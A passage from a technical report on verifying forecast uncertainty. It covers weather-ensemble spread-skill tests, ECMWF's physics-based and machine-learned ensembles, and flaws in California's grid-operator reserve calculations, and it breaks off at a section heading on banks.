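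| Test | Constant forecaster | Reversed forecaster | Exaggerated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spread against error | passes | passes | passes |
| Reliability budget | passes | passes | passes |
| Spread against error, sorted by spread | passes | fails | passes |
| Rank histogram | fails | fails | passes |
| Reliability diagram for an extreme event | fails | fails | fails |
| Dirkson and Buehner's three statistics | passes | passes | fails |

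The constant forecaster fails the histogram and the diagram only because a normal distribution is the wrong shape for a mixture of settled and unsettled days. If it reported that mixture instead, its forecasts would count as reliable on all six tests, just as the vendor who hid the volatile weeks passed a calibration check.

### The case for keeping the simple test

Leutbecher calls the comparison of ensemble variance with error an "indispensable basic tool". A reliable ensemble must pass this test whatever the shape of the distribution, so a clear failure shows that something is wrong. The calculation needs only two averages, which forecasters can compare across regions, altitudes and forecast ranges. If spread is smaller than error only in the tropics, for example, developers know where to look for a missing source of uncertainty.

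More detailed tests need more data. If each of 20 spread groups needs the 430 independent outcomes calculated earlier, the binned test needs 8,600 in total, which is more than 23 years of daily forecasts at one station. Adding neighbouring stations would not shorten this proportionally, because their outcomes are far from independent.

Forecasters can also accept Dirkson and Buehner's results without abandoning the equation. If the mean bias and the climatological variance bias are both zero, equal spread and error implies that the covariances match too. A forecaster who adds those two checks to the old test therefore gets the same information as from the three new statistics. Dirkson and Buehner still object that using the test encourages people to think reliability depends only on spread. Their tuning example supports this, because the harm came from assuming that a mismatch between spread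 and error must be a fault in the spread.

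## Weather centres' verification records, including machine-learned ensembles

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, expects centres that run global ensembles to exchange spread and error figures every month. In WMO (2001), the report of a meeting in Tokyo, its experts had recommended reporting both. The Japan Meteorological Agency now collects the results and explains the procedure in its *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024), which lists 13 centres, including the US weather service and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

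### The monthly exchange

Each centre calculates its own scores and uploads them, and the agency puts them on its website within a day. The scores cover the accuracy of the ensemble mean, the spread, the CRPS and the probabilities of chosen events, such as more than 10 millimetres of rain in a day. Centres report separately for the tropics and for the rest of each hemisphere. They must test the ensemble in the form they recommend to users, but before any statistical correction, so users can't judge corrected forecasts by these scores.

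The guideline includes a sample file for Japan's own ensemble, covering sea-level pressure in the Northern Hemisphere in October 2003:

| Forecast range | Error of the ensemble mean (hPa) | Spread (hPa) | Spread divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.73 | 2.13 | 1.23 |
| 5 days | 5.37 | 5.48 | 1.02 |
| 9 days | 7.41 | 7.32 | 0.99 |

The ensemble was much too wide on the first day and close to right afterwards. The guideline's formula for spread doesn't correct for ensemble size, so even a perfect ensemble with 25 members, as this one had, would have a ratio of spread to error of about 0.96. After that correction, the nine-day ratio is 1.03, so the ensemble was slightly too wide at that range, although the uncorrected ratio makes it look slightly too narrow.

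A second sample file lists how often an event happened for each number of ensemble members that forecast it. The event is pressure more than 1.5 standard deviations above normal, one day ahead. When 5 of the 25 members (20 percent) forecast it, it happened 6 percent of the time, and when 13 did, it happened 30 percent of the time. Someone who should act at a 20 percent risk would have done better to wait until 12 members agreed, rather than 5. Anyone can work this out from the published counts, but they cover only one month, which is too short to set a permanent threshold.

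The exchange is an imperfect check on the centres because they verify their own forecasts, and a centre that revises its figures overwrites the old file. Some centres' results are also still missing, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lead Centre on Verification of Ensemble Prediction System* website. However, the guideline's file-naming rules allow one centre to report on another's ensemble, and ECMWF publishes comparisons of this kind in its annual evaluation.

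Centres also have to decide what to treat as the truth. In many of the exchanged scores, each centre compares its forecasts with its own analysis, and a smoother analysis can make the errors look smaller. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that, for tropical winds about 1.5 kilometres up, ECMWF did not have the smallest two-day errors when each centre used its own analysis, but had the smallest overall when the centres used weather balloon measurements instead.

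### ECMWF's spread and error since the 1990s

ECMWF has the longest detailed record comparing ensemble spread with forecast error. Its forecasters start each ensemble member from slightly different weather, and in the 1990s they chose these differences mainly for how fast they would grow in the first days. According to Rodwell and colleagues, spread in 1996 roughly matched error for the first two days. Since then both have shrunk, and they match more closely at longer ranges. The researchers credit better observations, a better model and more realistic estimates of the uncertainty in each.

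Jung and Leutbecher (2008), in *Scale-dependent verification of ensemble forecasts*, examined the winter of 2006-07 in more detail, using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa. Forecasters use this height, roughly 5.5 kilometres, to map the large-scale flow. The ensemble was too wide for the first four days, about right on day 5 and too narrow after that.

They then separated the weather patterns by size, using the number of waves that fit around a circle of latitude. Up to three waves counted as planetary, 4 to 14 as the scale of ordinary storms and high-pressure systems, and 15 or more as smaller features. Nearly all the early excess was at the storm scale, especially over the North Atlantic and North Pacific. The later shortage came from both the storm and planetary scales. The variances of the three bands add up to the total, so a test of the total could miss too much spread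 in one band if another had too little.

The early excess was a practical problem because warnings of severe storms are most useful in the first four days. Reducing the starting differences alone would have made the ensemble even narrower after day 5. In November 2007 ECMWF cut the starting differences by 30 percent and at the same time introduced a more active version of the model, in which differences grew faster. In 69 test forecasts from the previous summer, the combination removed much of the early excess without leaving too little spread later.

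By the winter of 2024-25, Haiden and colleagues found a "very good overall match" between ensemble spread and error for the 500 hPa height in the Northern Hemisphere. For temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, the spread was too narrow, and more so than in the two previous winters. A good match at one level of the atmosphere therefore does not guarantee a good match at another.

Haiden and colleagues also sorted forecasts from ECMWF's and other centres' ensembles by spread. The spread was only a moderate guide to where and when errors would be large one day ahead, but a good one six days ahead. ECMWF's ensemble was the closest to the ideal line at six days, while Japan's was better for temperature at one day. ECMWF was an outsider testing the other centres' reported variance, and it published the results even though its own ensemble was not the best in every comparison.

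### When better scores led to implausible forecasts

In November 2024 ECMWF introduced a model upgrade that increased the spread of its ensemble forecasts of wind near the ground. In northern winters, the CRPS for wind improved by 12 percent one day ahead and 6 percent ten days ahead. The main reasons included the wider spread and changes to the wind calculation and the land surface. After the upgrade went live, however, ECMWF noticed that individual ensemble members sometimes predicted rather extreme winds.

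The next upgrade, in May 2026, reduced the spread again. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026), in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, report that scores for wind and precipitation became 1 to 3 percent worse, partly for this reason, even though the ensemble mean became about 1 percent more accurate. ECMWF accepted the worse scores, which seems reasonable to me because some users look at individual members or the highest forecast wind, and an average score gives little weight to a few extreme members. The published width of the wind forecast is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and the right width can depend on how people use the forecast.

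The same record shows that the ensemble, after several seasons of being slightly too narrow for the positions of tropical cyclones, became slightly too wide. ECMWF presents its results each year to a committee from its member states. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reproduces the committee's October 2025 assessment, in which the committee noted this change and welcomed the smallest three-day position errors so far. The member states pay for the forecasts and use them, so the committee has a reason to ask about faults. But it reviews figures that ECMWF has calculated and doesn't repeat the tests.

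### How machine-learned ensembles produce spread

A physics-based ensemble gets its spread from different starting conditions and from random changes to the model's equations. A machine-learned model has to learn the right spread from past weather, and the usual way of training a single forecast, minimising squared error, makes this harder. If a storm could arrive in either of two places, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error averages the two outcomes into a weak storm spread over both places. In *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS*, Alexe, Lang and colleagues report such excessive smoothing in ECMWF's first Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which they had trained to minimise squared error up to three days ahead.

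ECMWF's operational AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, learns from the CRPS instead. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes the training as follows:

1. The model makes four forecasts from the same past weather, with random noise added so that they differ.
2. The software compares all four with what happened and calculates their CRPS.
3. It adjusts the model to lower the score, then repeats the process.

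For a small ensemble, a common form of the CRPS takes the average distance between the members and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between pairs of members. Lower scores are better, so the second part rewards spread. Suppose all four members forecast 10°C and the temperature is 12. The score is 2. If the members had forecast 7, 9, 11 and 13, the score would have been 0.83, although their mean is also 10. If the temperature had been exactly 10, the identical forecasts would have scored 0 and the spread-out ones 0.33. Spread therefore raises the score slightly when the mean is right and lowers it by more when the mean is wrong, so the model learns to spread its members when its mean is likely to be wrong.

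Google's GenCast uses a different method, called diffusion. Millard, Carr and colleagues (2025) explain in *DEF* that GenCast has the same architecture as GraphCast, an earlier Google model that makes single forecasts, but a different training objective. During training, software adds random noise to real weather maps, and the model learns to identify the noise, given the weather just before. To make a forecast, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps until a weather map remains. Each ensemble member starts from different noise. The training objective does not directly compare the ensemble's spread with its error, so the spread will be right only if the model has learned the full range of weather that could follow.

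Millard and colleagues use diffusion to generate varied starting conditions for other AI models. Their system has a setting for how much these conditions differ, which they present as a way for informed users to regulate the forecast's uncertainty. This is convenient for research, but two users of the same model can report different variances for the same day. They can learn which setting was better only by comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

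### How well the AI ensembles' spread matched their errors

ECMWF first ran an experimental AI ensemble, based on diffusion, in June 2024. In its summary of that year's performance, ECMWF judged that the ensemble's spread matched its error about as well as the physics-based ensemble's did. The developers then switched to training with the CRPS. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reported that, for 500 hPa height, the new model's spread matched its error less well than the physics-based ensemble's did. ECMWF still chose this approach for AIFS ENS, which became operational on 1 July 2025 with 51 forecasts per run.

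The problem the developers found persisted beyond the research version. ECMWF's public list of known faults in AIFS ENS includes too much spread for a range of variables. For temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, the ensemble was too wide from day 2 to day 8. According to the list, the starting conditions of AIFS ENS members differ by as much as those in the physics-based ensemble. This may be part of the cause, because ECMWF chose the size of those differences for the physics-based model, which has larger errors and so needs more spread.

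Near the ground, the comparison favours the AI model. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) compared daily spread and error over a large area for forecasts five days ahead. In both ensembles, the spread was a useful guide to how the error would change from day to day, and spread and error were closer together in the AI ensemble. This result does not contradict the fault list, which concerns different heights. A buyer who asks whether the AI ensemble is well calibrated needs to specify the variable and how many days ahead.

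AIFS ENS is more accurate overall. Haiden and Chevallier report that the AI forecasts typically reduce errors by 5 to 15 percent a few days ahead. The model's better CRPS is not good evidence that its spread is right, though, because smaller errors can outweigh a wrong spread in that score. The model was also trained to minimise the CRPS. Training on a proper score is sensible, but an evaluator looking for faults that training missed should use other tests as well.

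Most of this evidence comes from ECMWF, which built both ensembles. Its annual evaluations have different lead authors from its papers on the AI model, and it publishes unfavourable results, but neither is a test by an outsider. The monthly exchange may not provide one soon, because files under the 2024 guideline identify an ensemble only by its centre's name, which leaves no separate label for a centre's second operational ensemble.

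Test results can also go out of date when a model's inputs change. AIFS takes its starting conditions from ECMWF's physics-based system. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ECMWF ran the unchanged first version of AIFS with starting conditions from the May 2026 upgrade, errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 percent. ECMWF trained the second version further on the new data, which removed most of the problem but left slightly worse temperature forecasts in the Arctic. The ensemble's second version also has a new training objective that works at several spatial scales, so the first version's spread results may not apply to it.

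### Why weather forecasts are easy to check

Weather centres can find these faults because they can compare their forecasts with measurements from instruments that are independent of their forecasting models. Ground stations and weather balloons around the world report every day, and centres share the measurements. A company forecasting demand for its own products can check its forecasts only against its own sales records, which an outsider would have to ask for.

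Even with shared instruments, observations and forecasts differ in scale. A thermometer measures the temperature at one point, while a model gives an average over an area at least several kilometres across. Haiden found that this mismatch accounts for most of the measured error in short-range forecasts of temperature near the ground. Evaluators have to allow for it, as they do for instrument error.

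Centres also keep their forecasts. A shared archive called TIGGE holds ensembles from several centres, so a researcher can compare them years later for the same days and places. TIGGE stores them in reduced detail, and Haiden and colleagues warn that the way centres reduce it may affect the spread, especially in the first few days. Outsiders can also make AI forecasts themselves, because ECMWF has released both AIFS models on a public website.

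A long record also needs a fixed reference, since some years are easier to forecast than others. ECMWF uses ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made with one unchanging version of its model. It runs forecasts from ERA5 and gives each one a normal distribution based on the errors of the previous 30 days. If the operational ensemble improves and this reference doesn't, the system has probably got better. When the skill of ECMWF's single rainfall forecasts began to fall in 2022, the ERA5 forecasts became worse too, which suggested that the cause was less predictable weather rather than a fault in the newer model.

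Centres can run a current model on past dates to get more test cases. ECMWF did this with its seasonal forecasting system for the years 1981 to 2016. These *re-forecasts* test the version in use now, whereas an archive of old forecasts mostly tests versions the centre has replaced.

### Rare events and long-range forecasts

An average over a hemisphere and a season contains very few dangerous days. ECMWF therefore runs a separate test of its index for extreme weather, which counts an event as extreme if it exceeds the 95th percentile for that station and time of year, or about one day in 20. This threshold gives evaluators enough cases, but a storm that causes serious damage may be far rarer.

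ECMWF also tracks large failures in forecasts of temperature near the ground by recording how often the ensemble's CRPS exceeds 5 degrees. Outside the tropics, the share of these failures fell from about 7 percent to 3 percent over 20 years, though it is still about twice as high in winter as in summer. Haiden found that the AI ensemble usually had 10 to 20 percent fewer of them in winter, and occasionally half as many.

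The remaining failures are more common in some conditions than in others. In Siberia, forecasts five days ahead sometimes had very large errors during severe cold and tended to be too warm. The physics-based ensemble also predicted unusual cold less skilfully than unusual warmth, although its predictions of cold had improved over five years. A power company planning for the coldest night of the winter would want to know about both problems, but a figure for average spread would not show either.

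The AI models predict a tropical cyclone's position better than the physics-based model does, but they tend to underestimate its strength. An emergency planner who relied on the overall scores could reasonably choose the AI forecast and then expect too little wind.

For seasonal forecasts, outcomes arrive too slowly for a proper test. In May 2024 ECMWF's seasonal system predicted 23 Atlantic tropical storms that year, plus or minus 4, and there were 18. In October it predicted 8 over the South Indian Ocean, plus or minus 2, and there were 13. Both outcomes fell outside the stated range, but if that range is one standard deviation either way, about a third of outcomes should fall outside it. Detecting a 10 percent overstatement would require 430 outcomes, which would take more than four centuries at one Atlantic season a year. The 36 years of re-forecasts would be enough to detect a 50 percent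 overstatement.

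## Power grids: forecast uncertainty that sets reserves

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match from minute to minute, so operators hold spare generating capacity in case their forecasts are wrong. In California, software calculates how much to hold from the size of past forecast errors. If those errors look larger, the operator buys more reserve and customers pay for it, even if the forecast stays the same.

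The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has a Department of Market Monitoring that checks such calculations and publishes its findings. The department belongs to the same organisation as the forecasters, but it does not produce the uncertainty figures. It has tested both the figures and their effect on purchases.

### From forecast errors to megawatts

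CAISO forecasts *net load*, which is demand minus the output of wind and solar plants. Gas plants, batteries, dams and imports have to supply the rest. Net load climbs steeply in the late afternoon and evening as solar output fades.

In November 2016 CAISO began buying "flexible ramping" capacity, meaning the ability of power plants to raise or lower their output at short notice. Westendorf (2018), in *Flexible Ramping Product Uncertainty Calculation and Implementation Issues*, a report for the monitor, describes how the market software should have set the amount:

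1. For each hour of the day, it collects the net-load forecast errors from the last 40 weekdays, or from the last 20 weekend days for a weekend.
2. It sorts the errors and finds the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.
3. The 97.5th percentile becomes the upward requirement, and the 2.5th becomes the downward one.

Suppose net load exceeded the forecast by more than 900 megawatts (MW) in only 2.5 percent of past cases. The upward requirement is then 900 MW. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the requirement is 1.96 standard deviations, so overstating the standard deviation by 10 percent raises the requirement by 10 percent, as with the depots' safety stock. The software buys no more than the requirement, and may buy less when reserve is expensive, because it compares the price of reserve with the expected cost of a shortage.

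### Subtracting the wrong forecast

Each run of the market software uses a final forecast for one interval and a provisional forecast for the next. The forecast error for an interval is its final forecast minus the provisional forecast from the run before. CAISO's software instead took both numbers from the same run, and subtracted the provisional forecast for the next interval from the final forecast for the current one. This made-up example shows the difference, in megawatts:

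| | Afternoon, net load rising | Night, net load falling |
|---|---|---|
| First run, final forecast for interval 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| First run, provisional forecast for interval 2 | 30,200 | 29,800 |
| Second run, final forecast for interval 2 | 30,250 | 29,850 |
| Correct error (third row minus second row) | +50 | +50 |
| Error the software recorded (first row minus second row) | -200 | +200 |

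The software was recording the expected change in net load with its sign reversed. CAISO had already planned for that change, so the figure contained almost no information about forecast uncertainty.

In the afternoon, when net load was rising, most of the recorded errors were negative. Sometimes even the 97.5th percentile of these errors was below zero, and the software then set the upward requirement to zero. Westendorf calculated that the upward requirement was too low on average by about 270 MW in the five-minute market between 2 and 6 p.m., and by about 460 MW in the 15-minute market between 2 and 7 p.m. These were among the hours when the market most often ran short of supply.

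Westendorf recalculated the upward requirements in the 15-minute market for March to December 2017:

| Likely effect of the error | Share of intervals | Correct requirement (MW) | Requirement used (MW) | Amount bought (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices or purchases | 50% | 949 | 541 | 564 |
| Higher prices or purchases | 15% | 614 | 1,274 | 1,254 |
| Higher purchases only | 31% | 585 | 959 | 953 |
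| None | 4% | 608 | 613 | 832 |

CAISO therefore bought too little upward capacity in up to about half of the intervals, and too much in most of the others. The average requirement, weighting each row by its share, was 783 MW, compared with a correct average of 772 MW. An auditor who looked only at averages would have found a difference of less than 2 percent. Like the reversed weather forecaster, the software got the average width almost right but assigned the individual widths to the wrong times.

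Checking the requirements against CAISO's own error records would probably not have exposed the fault either. The requirements were percentiles of those records, so about the right share of the recorded errors would have fallen within them. To find the fault, an auditor had to go back to the forecasts and recalculate the errors.

The monitor noticed the problem because of its daily pattern. In its May 2017 annual report, it wrote that the requirements seemed to imply systematic forecast errors at certain hours, and that someone should find out why. Forecasters can easily correct an error that has the same sign at the same time every day, so a large one that persists is suspicious. The monitor identified the faulty subtraction in February 2018, and CAISO began using corrected figures on 22 February, nearly 16 months after the product's launch. In March, CAISO fixed two smaller faults, including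 one that combined load data from one interval with wind and solar data from the previous interval.

The correction did not immediately carry through to purchases, because the software also capped the requirements. CAISO had calculated the caps in 2016 from the faulty errors and had not updated them or described them in its manuals. The caps should have applied only to rare outliers, but the downward cap in the 15-minute market applied in more than 40 percent of hours from August to October 2017. After the February correction, the five-minute caps for PacifiCorp West, one of the utility PacifiCorp's two grid areas, applied in about 80 percent of intervals, replacing the corrected requirements with values based on the faulty errors.

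Westendorf thought the errors had probably made shortages more frequent, but could not say whether correct requirements would have prevented any particular shortage. The software might not have bought the extra capacity at the going price, or a full transmission line might have kept that capacity from reaching the area that needed it.

### A width that depends on the forecast

In February 2023 CAISO replaced this procedure, which it calls the histogram method, with a regression. The histogram method gives nearly the same requirement for a given hour from one day to the next. CAISO wanted the requirement to rise on days when the forecasts of load, wind and solar pointed to larger errors and to fall on other days, just as weather centres want an ensemble's spread to widen when larger errors are likely and narrow when they are not.

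The method is a form of *quantile regression*, which fits a curve that a chosen share of outcomes should fall below. As *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (Jeong, 2023) explains, the software first fits separate curves for load, solar and wind to predict extreme errors from the size of the forecast. It combines the three predictions into one number, the "mosaic" variable, and fits a final curve relating net-load errors to it. It then applies these curves to the latest forecasts to get the requirement. At the time of the review, it used the previous 180 days of data, with separate curves for each hour and for weekdays and weekends.

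Jeong, who also works for the monitor, compared the two methods from February to September 2023 using four measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of errors that stayed within the requirement.
- *Requirement* is the average number of megawatts.
- *Closeness* is the average distance between the requirement and the actual error.
- *Exceedance* is the average amount by which an error passed the requirement, when it did.

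For upward capacity in the 15-minute market, the results were:

| | Regression, all hours | Histogram, all hours | Regression, 4–9 p.m. | Histogram, 4–9 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 96% | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Requirement (MW) | 1,367 | 1,510 | 1,765 | 1,801 |
| Closeness (MW) | 1,337 | 1,464 | 1,604 | 1,632 |
| Exceedance (MW) | 320 | 310 | 424 | 375 |

A method can do well on any one of these measures by doing badly on another. For example, a limit that 97.5 percent of errors should stay below has to be far above most of them, so a method can score better on closeness to the typical error by setting its limits too low.

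Jeong concluded that neither method was clearly better. The regression required 143 MW less reserve on average, but errors exceeded its limit about 4 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the histogram and a target of 2.5 percent.

A proper scoring rule can weigh the smaller purchases against the extra misses. For a 97.5th percentile, the rule described earlier adds 0.975 points for each megawatt of shortfall and 0.025 for each megawatt of surplus, so lower scores are better. Jeong's averages imply a score of about 46 for the regression and 45 for the histogram over all hours, but the coverage figures are rounded, so that gap is too small to be meaningful. Between 4 and 9 p.m. the scores are about 60 and 55, a difference too large to come from rounding. The histogram therefore did better in the evening, when a shortage is most likely, although eight months of closely related errors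 may be too little data to confirm that it is the better method for those hours.

Coverage counts only how often errors pass one limit, so testing it takes many more outcomes than a spread-skill comparison does. Detecting a fall in coverage from 97.5 to 96 percent takes about 980 independent outcomes, or 2.7 years of daily records for a single hour of the day. But coverage tests the percentile that sets how much reserve the operator buys. It also works when large errors are more common in one direction, where even a correct standard deviation can give the wrong percentile.

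### Why the regression added so little

The regression data contained very few extreme errors. On weekdays, 180 days of data give about 514 errors for each hour, and only 2.5 percent of them, or 13, lie above the curve. On weekends there are about 205 errors, with five above the curve. In the fit, each point above the curve counts 39 times as much as each point below, so those few points largely determine the curve's three coefficients. Jeong found a correlation of 0.78 between one 15-minute error and the next, so the points above the curve may also come from only a few days.

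Some of the resulting curves gave absurd requirements, which ranged from -870,000 to 400,000 MW without caps. Demand on the whole western North American grid peaked at 168,500 MW in July 2026, according to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026). Requirements went beyond 10,000 MW in either direction in about 0.8 percent of cases, and the caps kept these values out of the market.

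Jeong also tested whether each coefficient was statistically distinguishable from zero, and found that 35 percent were. The solar curves did best, with more than 90 percent of coefficients passing at some hours around sunrise and sunset, probably because those times shift over 180 days. For the final curve, which sets the upward requirement, only about 20 percent passed. CAISO therefore had little evidence for the adjustments it was making, although the forecasts could still be useful, since 13 observations may be too few to detect a real relationship.

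In another test, Jeong replaced the mosaic variable with random numbers, and the average requirement hardly changed at most hours of the day. This is limited evidence against the variable, because a method that moved reserve from calm days to risky ones could leave every hourly average the same. The coverage and exceedance figures are more informative, and they show little benefit from any such shift. Between 7 and 11 a.m., using the mosaic variable instead of random numbers changed the regression's average requirement by about 500 MW, but the regression had lower coverage than the histogram.

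One of Jeong's technical objections is less convincing. The error is the five-minute forecast minus the 15-minute forecast. The first three curves predict this error from the 15-minute forecast, so that forecast appears on both sides of the equation, which Jeong calls a specification error. This changes the meaning of the slope but not the predicted limit, because once the 15-minute forecast is known, the 97.5th percentile of the error is the 97.5th percentile of the five-minute forecast minus a known number.

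Jeong had to rebuild the model to run these tests because the outside vendor that developed it did not give CAISO the usual statistical diagnostics, and the fitting algorithm was not public. The rebuilt version gave similar requirements, but its coefficients did not always match the original's. CAISO was therefore buying reserves based on a model whose statistical reliability it could not easily check.

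CAISO had chosen the regression after comparing several models before the launch, but according to a footnote in Jeong's review, the data for that comparison were again calculated by subtracting the wrong interval's provisional forecast. If the resulting "errors" included part of the expected change in net load, as in 2016, a method based on solar forecasts would have looked more useful than it was, because solar output drives much of that change and forecasts predict it well.

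### CAISO's reply and later changes

The monitor recommended going back to the histogram while CAISO developed something better, but CAISO kept the regression. Motley (2024), CAISO's director of short-term forecasting, told its board in *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis* that the regression captured actual errors better overall and cost less because its average requirements were lower. Motley supported the claim with a comparison at "critical times". The comparison includes only cases where the error exceeded at least one method's requirement, so it shows how the methods missed but not how much reserve they required on ordinary days.

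The two sides agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Motley acknowledged that coverage for both directions together was slightly below the 95 percent target, and worse at weekends. Jeong's table shows 96 percent coverage in each direction, which leaves about 92 percent of errors between the two limits.

CAISO then worked on improving the sample. Motley proposed combining weekdays and weekends, which would give the weekend curves more data. A second change was to draw half the sample from the days just before the date being estimated and half from the days just after the same date a year earlier. An estimate for early June then uses some data from the previous June and July, instead of only data from winter and spring.

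*Imbalance Reserves (IR) Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary* (Steckel, 2025) tested settings for a new reserve that CAISO planned to buy a day ahead. The forecasting team simulated two years of requirements for seven grid areas, with about 70,000 intervals in each. It recommended a 150-day sample, caps based on more representative data, and screening to remove records with faults such as outdated forecasts. Screening made little difference in most areas, but it made misses much smaller in those with poor data.

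The team also considered lowering one of the caps from the 99th percentile of past errors to the 98.5th. That would have reduced the requirements but pushed coverage further below target in several areas. In most of those areas, misses would have grown proportionally more than the requirements fell. The team kept the 99th percentile.

To compare settings, Steckel converted coverage, requirement and exceedance to a common scale and averaged them with equal weight. The single score is convenient, but its weights determine how many megawatts of extra reserve are worth one fewer miss. Steckel lists *pinball loss*, the proper scoring rule for quantiles, as a possible addition. The weights in pinball loss follow from the chosen percentile, so analysts would not have to invent them.

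During this work, CAISO found that about half of the data set had a time shift between the day-ahead forecasts and the later ones. Correcting it lowered the requirements and moved the highest ones to the summer. This was at least the third time that forecasts for different times had been mixed up in the calculation, although CAISO caught this one before the reserve went on sale. An auditor can check for this problem by shifting one series forward or back by an interval. If the errors get smaller, the original data were probably misaligned.

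### The percentile as a policy decision

On 1 May 2026, CAISO opened a day-ahead market that also includes PacifiCorp's two grid areas. The market buys *imbalance reserves*, which cover changes in the net-load forecast between one day and the next. CAISO had tested the market with reserve requirements set at the 97.5th percentile of forecast errors but launched it with the 90th.

For normal errors, this change lowers the upward requirement from 1.96 standard deviations to 1.28, a cut of 35 percent. Reducing every reported standard deviation by the same percentage would have the same effect. By the stock formula, the 90th percentile is right if a missing megawatt costs nine times as much as a surplus one, and the 97.5th is right if it costs 39 times as much. That ratio can't be estimated from past forecast errors, because it depends on how much harm a shortage would do.

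CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Configurable Parameters Working Group Presentation* (2026) supported the 90th percentile and urged CAISO to be ready to go lower. The monitor argued that a small requirement would limit the financial risk of a new product while CAISO gained experience, and that CAISO should raise it only if results showed a clear need. It also suggested using different percentiles in different areas. PacifiCorp's areas must pass a test of sufficient capacity that uses the same requirement. Unlike California, other areas may have no separate programme requiring power plants to offer their capacity, so a percentile that is wasteful in California could be useful there.

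The California Energy Storage Alliance's *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* (2026) warned of the opposite risk. The alliance, which represents an industry that can sell these reserves, did not oppose the launch. But it argued that smaller requirements and looser settings would make grid operators doubt that the reserves would be there when needed, and that operators would then go back to adding capacity by hand, which might cost more. The alliance preferred to control costs through the rule that lets the software buy less when prices are high.

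Staff of the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's utility regulator, said in the same consultation that even the 90th percentile was too high. From five days of market tests, they estimated that imbalance reserves and a related product would cost about $508 million a year, down from the $1 billion to $2 billion implied by earlier settings. They put the whole market's projected benefit to California at $100 million to $200 million. They also worried that customers would pay twice, because many of the power plants that would be paid already had contracts requiring them to offer their capacity.

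Their main evidence on the percentile was what CAISO's operators had done in 2024, when they added reserve by hand:

| Percentile of forecast error used | Hours in 2024 | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5th | 288 | 3% |
| 75th | 2,533 | 29% |
| 50th | 1,723 | 20% |
| No addition | 4,216 | 48% |

This shows that experienced operators rarely thought the 97.5th percentile was necessary. It doesn't show how large the errors turned out to be, which would be a better test. The operators could also see each day's conditions before choosing, so their record supports a percentile that varies from day to day at least as well as it supports a low one.

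CAISO's operating procedure does vary the percentile, which surprised some of its customers. Six Cities, a group of municipal utilities in southern California, understood that when CAISO expected peak load to exceed 42,000 MW, a later step in the day-ahead process would buy enough capacity to reach the 97.5th percentile. The group said this would reverse the decision to use the 90th percentile on those days. San Diego Gas & Electric had the same concern and complained that CAISO had not raised it earlier. Using more reserve on high-demand days may well be sensible, since a shortage would do more harm then. But anyone checking CAISO's reserves against the published 90th percentile would need to know about the later step.

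### The first three months

The reserves have cost far less than the regulator's staff expected. Hildebrandt (2026, *Department of Market Monitoring report*) found that payments totaled about $10.6 million from May to July, and that prices were below $5 per megawatt-hour in most hours. The staff's estimate also included the related product, which cost about $10.3 million a month. Together the two products cost about $42 million over the three months, or $166 million a year at that rate, which is roughly a third of the estimate.

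The lower percentile is only one possible reason for the low costs. CAISO's *Energy Market Observations Report* (2026) attributes the stable launch partly to real bids from power plants and partly to the cautious settings. Before the launch, the commission's staff had pointed out that CAISO itself was supplying more than half of the reserve bids in the tests. The low costs therefore can't show how much the choice of the 90th percentile saved customers.

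The storage alliance's prediction has not come true so far. Operators added capacity by hand in 139 hours of July 2026, down from 452 in July 2025, and Hildebrandt reports that the average addition fell from 835 MW to 125 MW. CAISO credits the new reserves and the sharing of resources with neighbouring areas. Weather differences between the two summers could also have contributed, and the figures don't include August and September, when demand is often high.

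CAISO's report also plots the average forecast error for each hour inside the band of reserves. This is a weak test because positive and negative errors cancel out, so the average could fall inside even a very narrow band. A test of the 90th percentile would count how often errors exceeded the upward requirement, which should happen about one time in ten.

The operators used only a small part of the reserves. Other power plants and extra imports covered most of the forecast errors. An even lower percentile might not be safe, though, because imports may not be available when the whole region is short. During a heatwave from 24 to 27 July, wildfires restricted transfers across parts of the western grid while demand was close to its peak for the season.

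CAISO requires less reserve for the three areas as a group than for the areas separately, because their largest errors don't usually occur at the same time. In July, this sharing reduced the total upward requirement by about 510 MW on average. If a region-wide heatwave made the errors occur together, the reduction would be too large, even if each area's own percentile were exactly right. Checking coverage one area at a time would not reveal this, so the reduction needs a separate check.

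### Who sets the target and who checks it

The monitor now routinely reviews the uncertainty calculation. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) has a chapter on uncertainty, with results for three uses of the calculation. The monitor can recommend changes, but CAISO can decline them, as it did when the monitor recommended returning to the histogram.

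The EU's 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation legally requires operators to hold enough reserve to cover imbalances in each direction at least 99 percent of the time, based on at least a year of records. Elia, Belgium's grid operator, has calculated its reserve needs daily since 2020, using machine learning to estimate the risk of an imbalance from the conditions it expects the next day. The Belgian energy regulator, CREG, approves the method.

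A legal minimum limits the operator's choice but makes the estimate harder. Only one error in 100 lies beyond the 99th percentile, compared with one in 40 beyond the 97.5th, so a model has even fewer extreme cases to learn from. Approving a method in advance doesn't guarantee that the software follows it. CAISO's manual for its 2016 product described the correct subtraction, so a regulator who read only the manual would have found nothing wrong.

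## Banks: reported risk when the reporter gains from a low number

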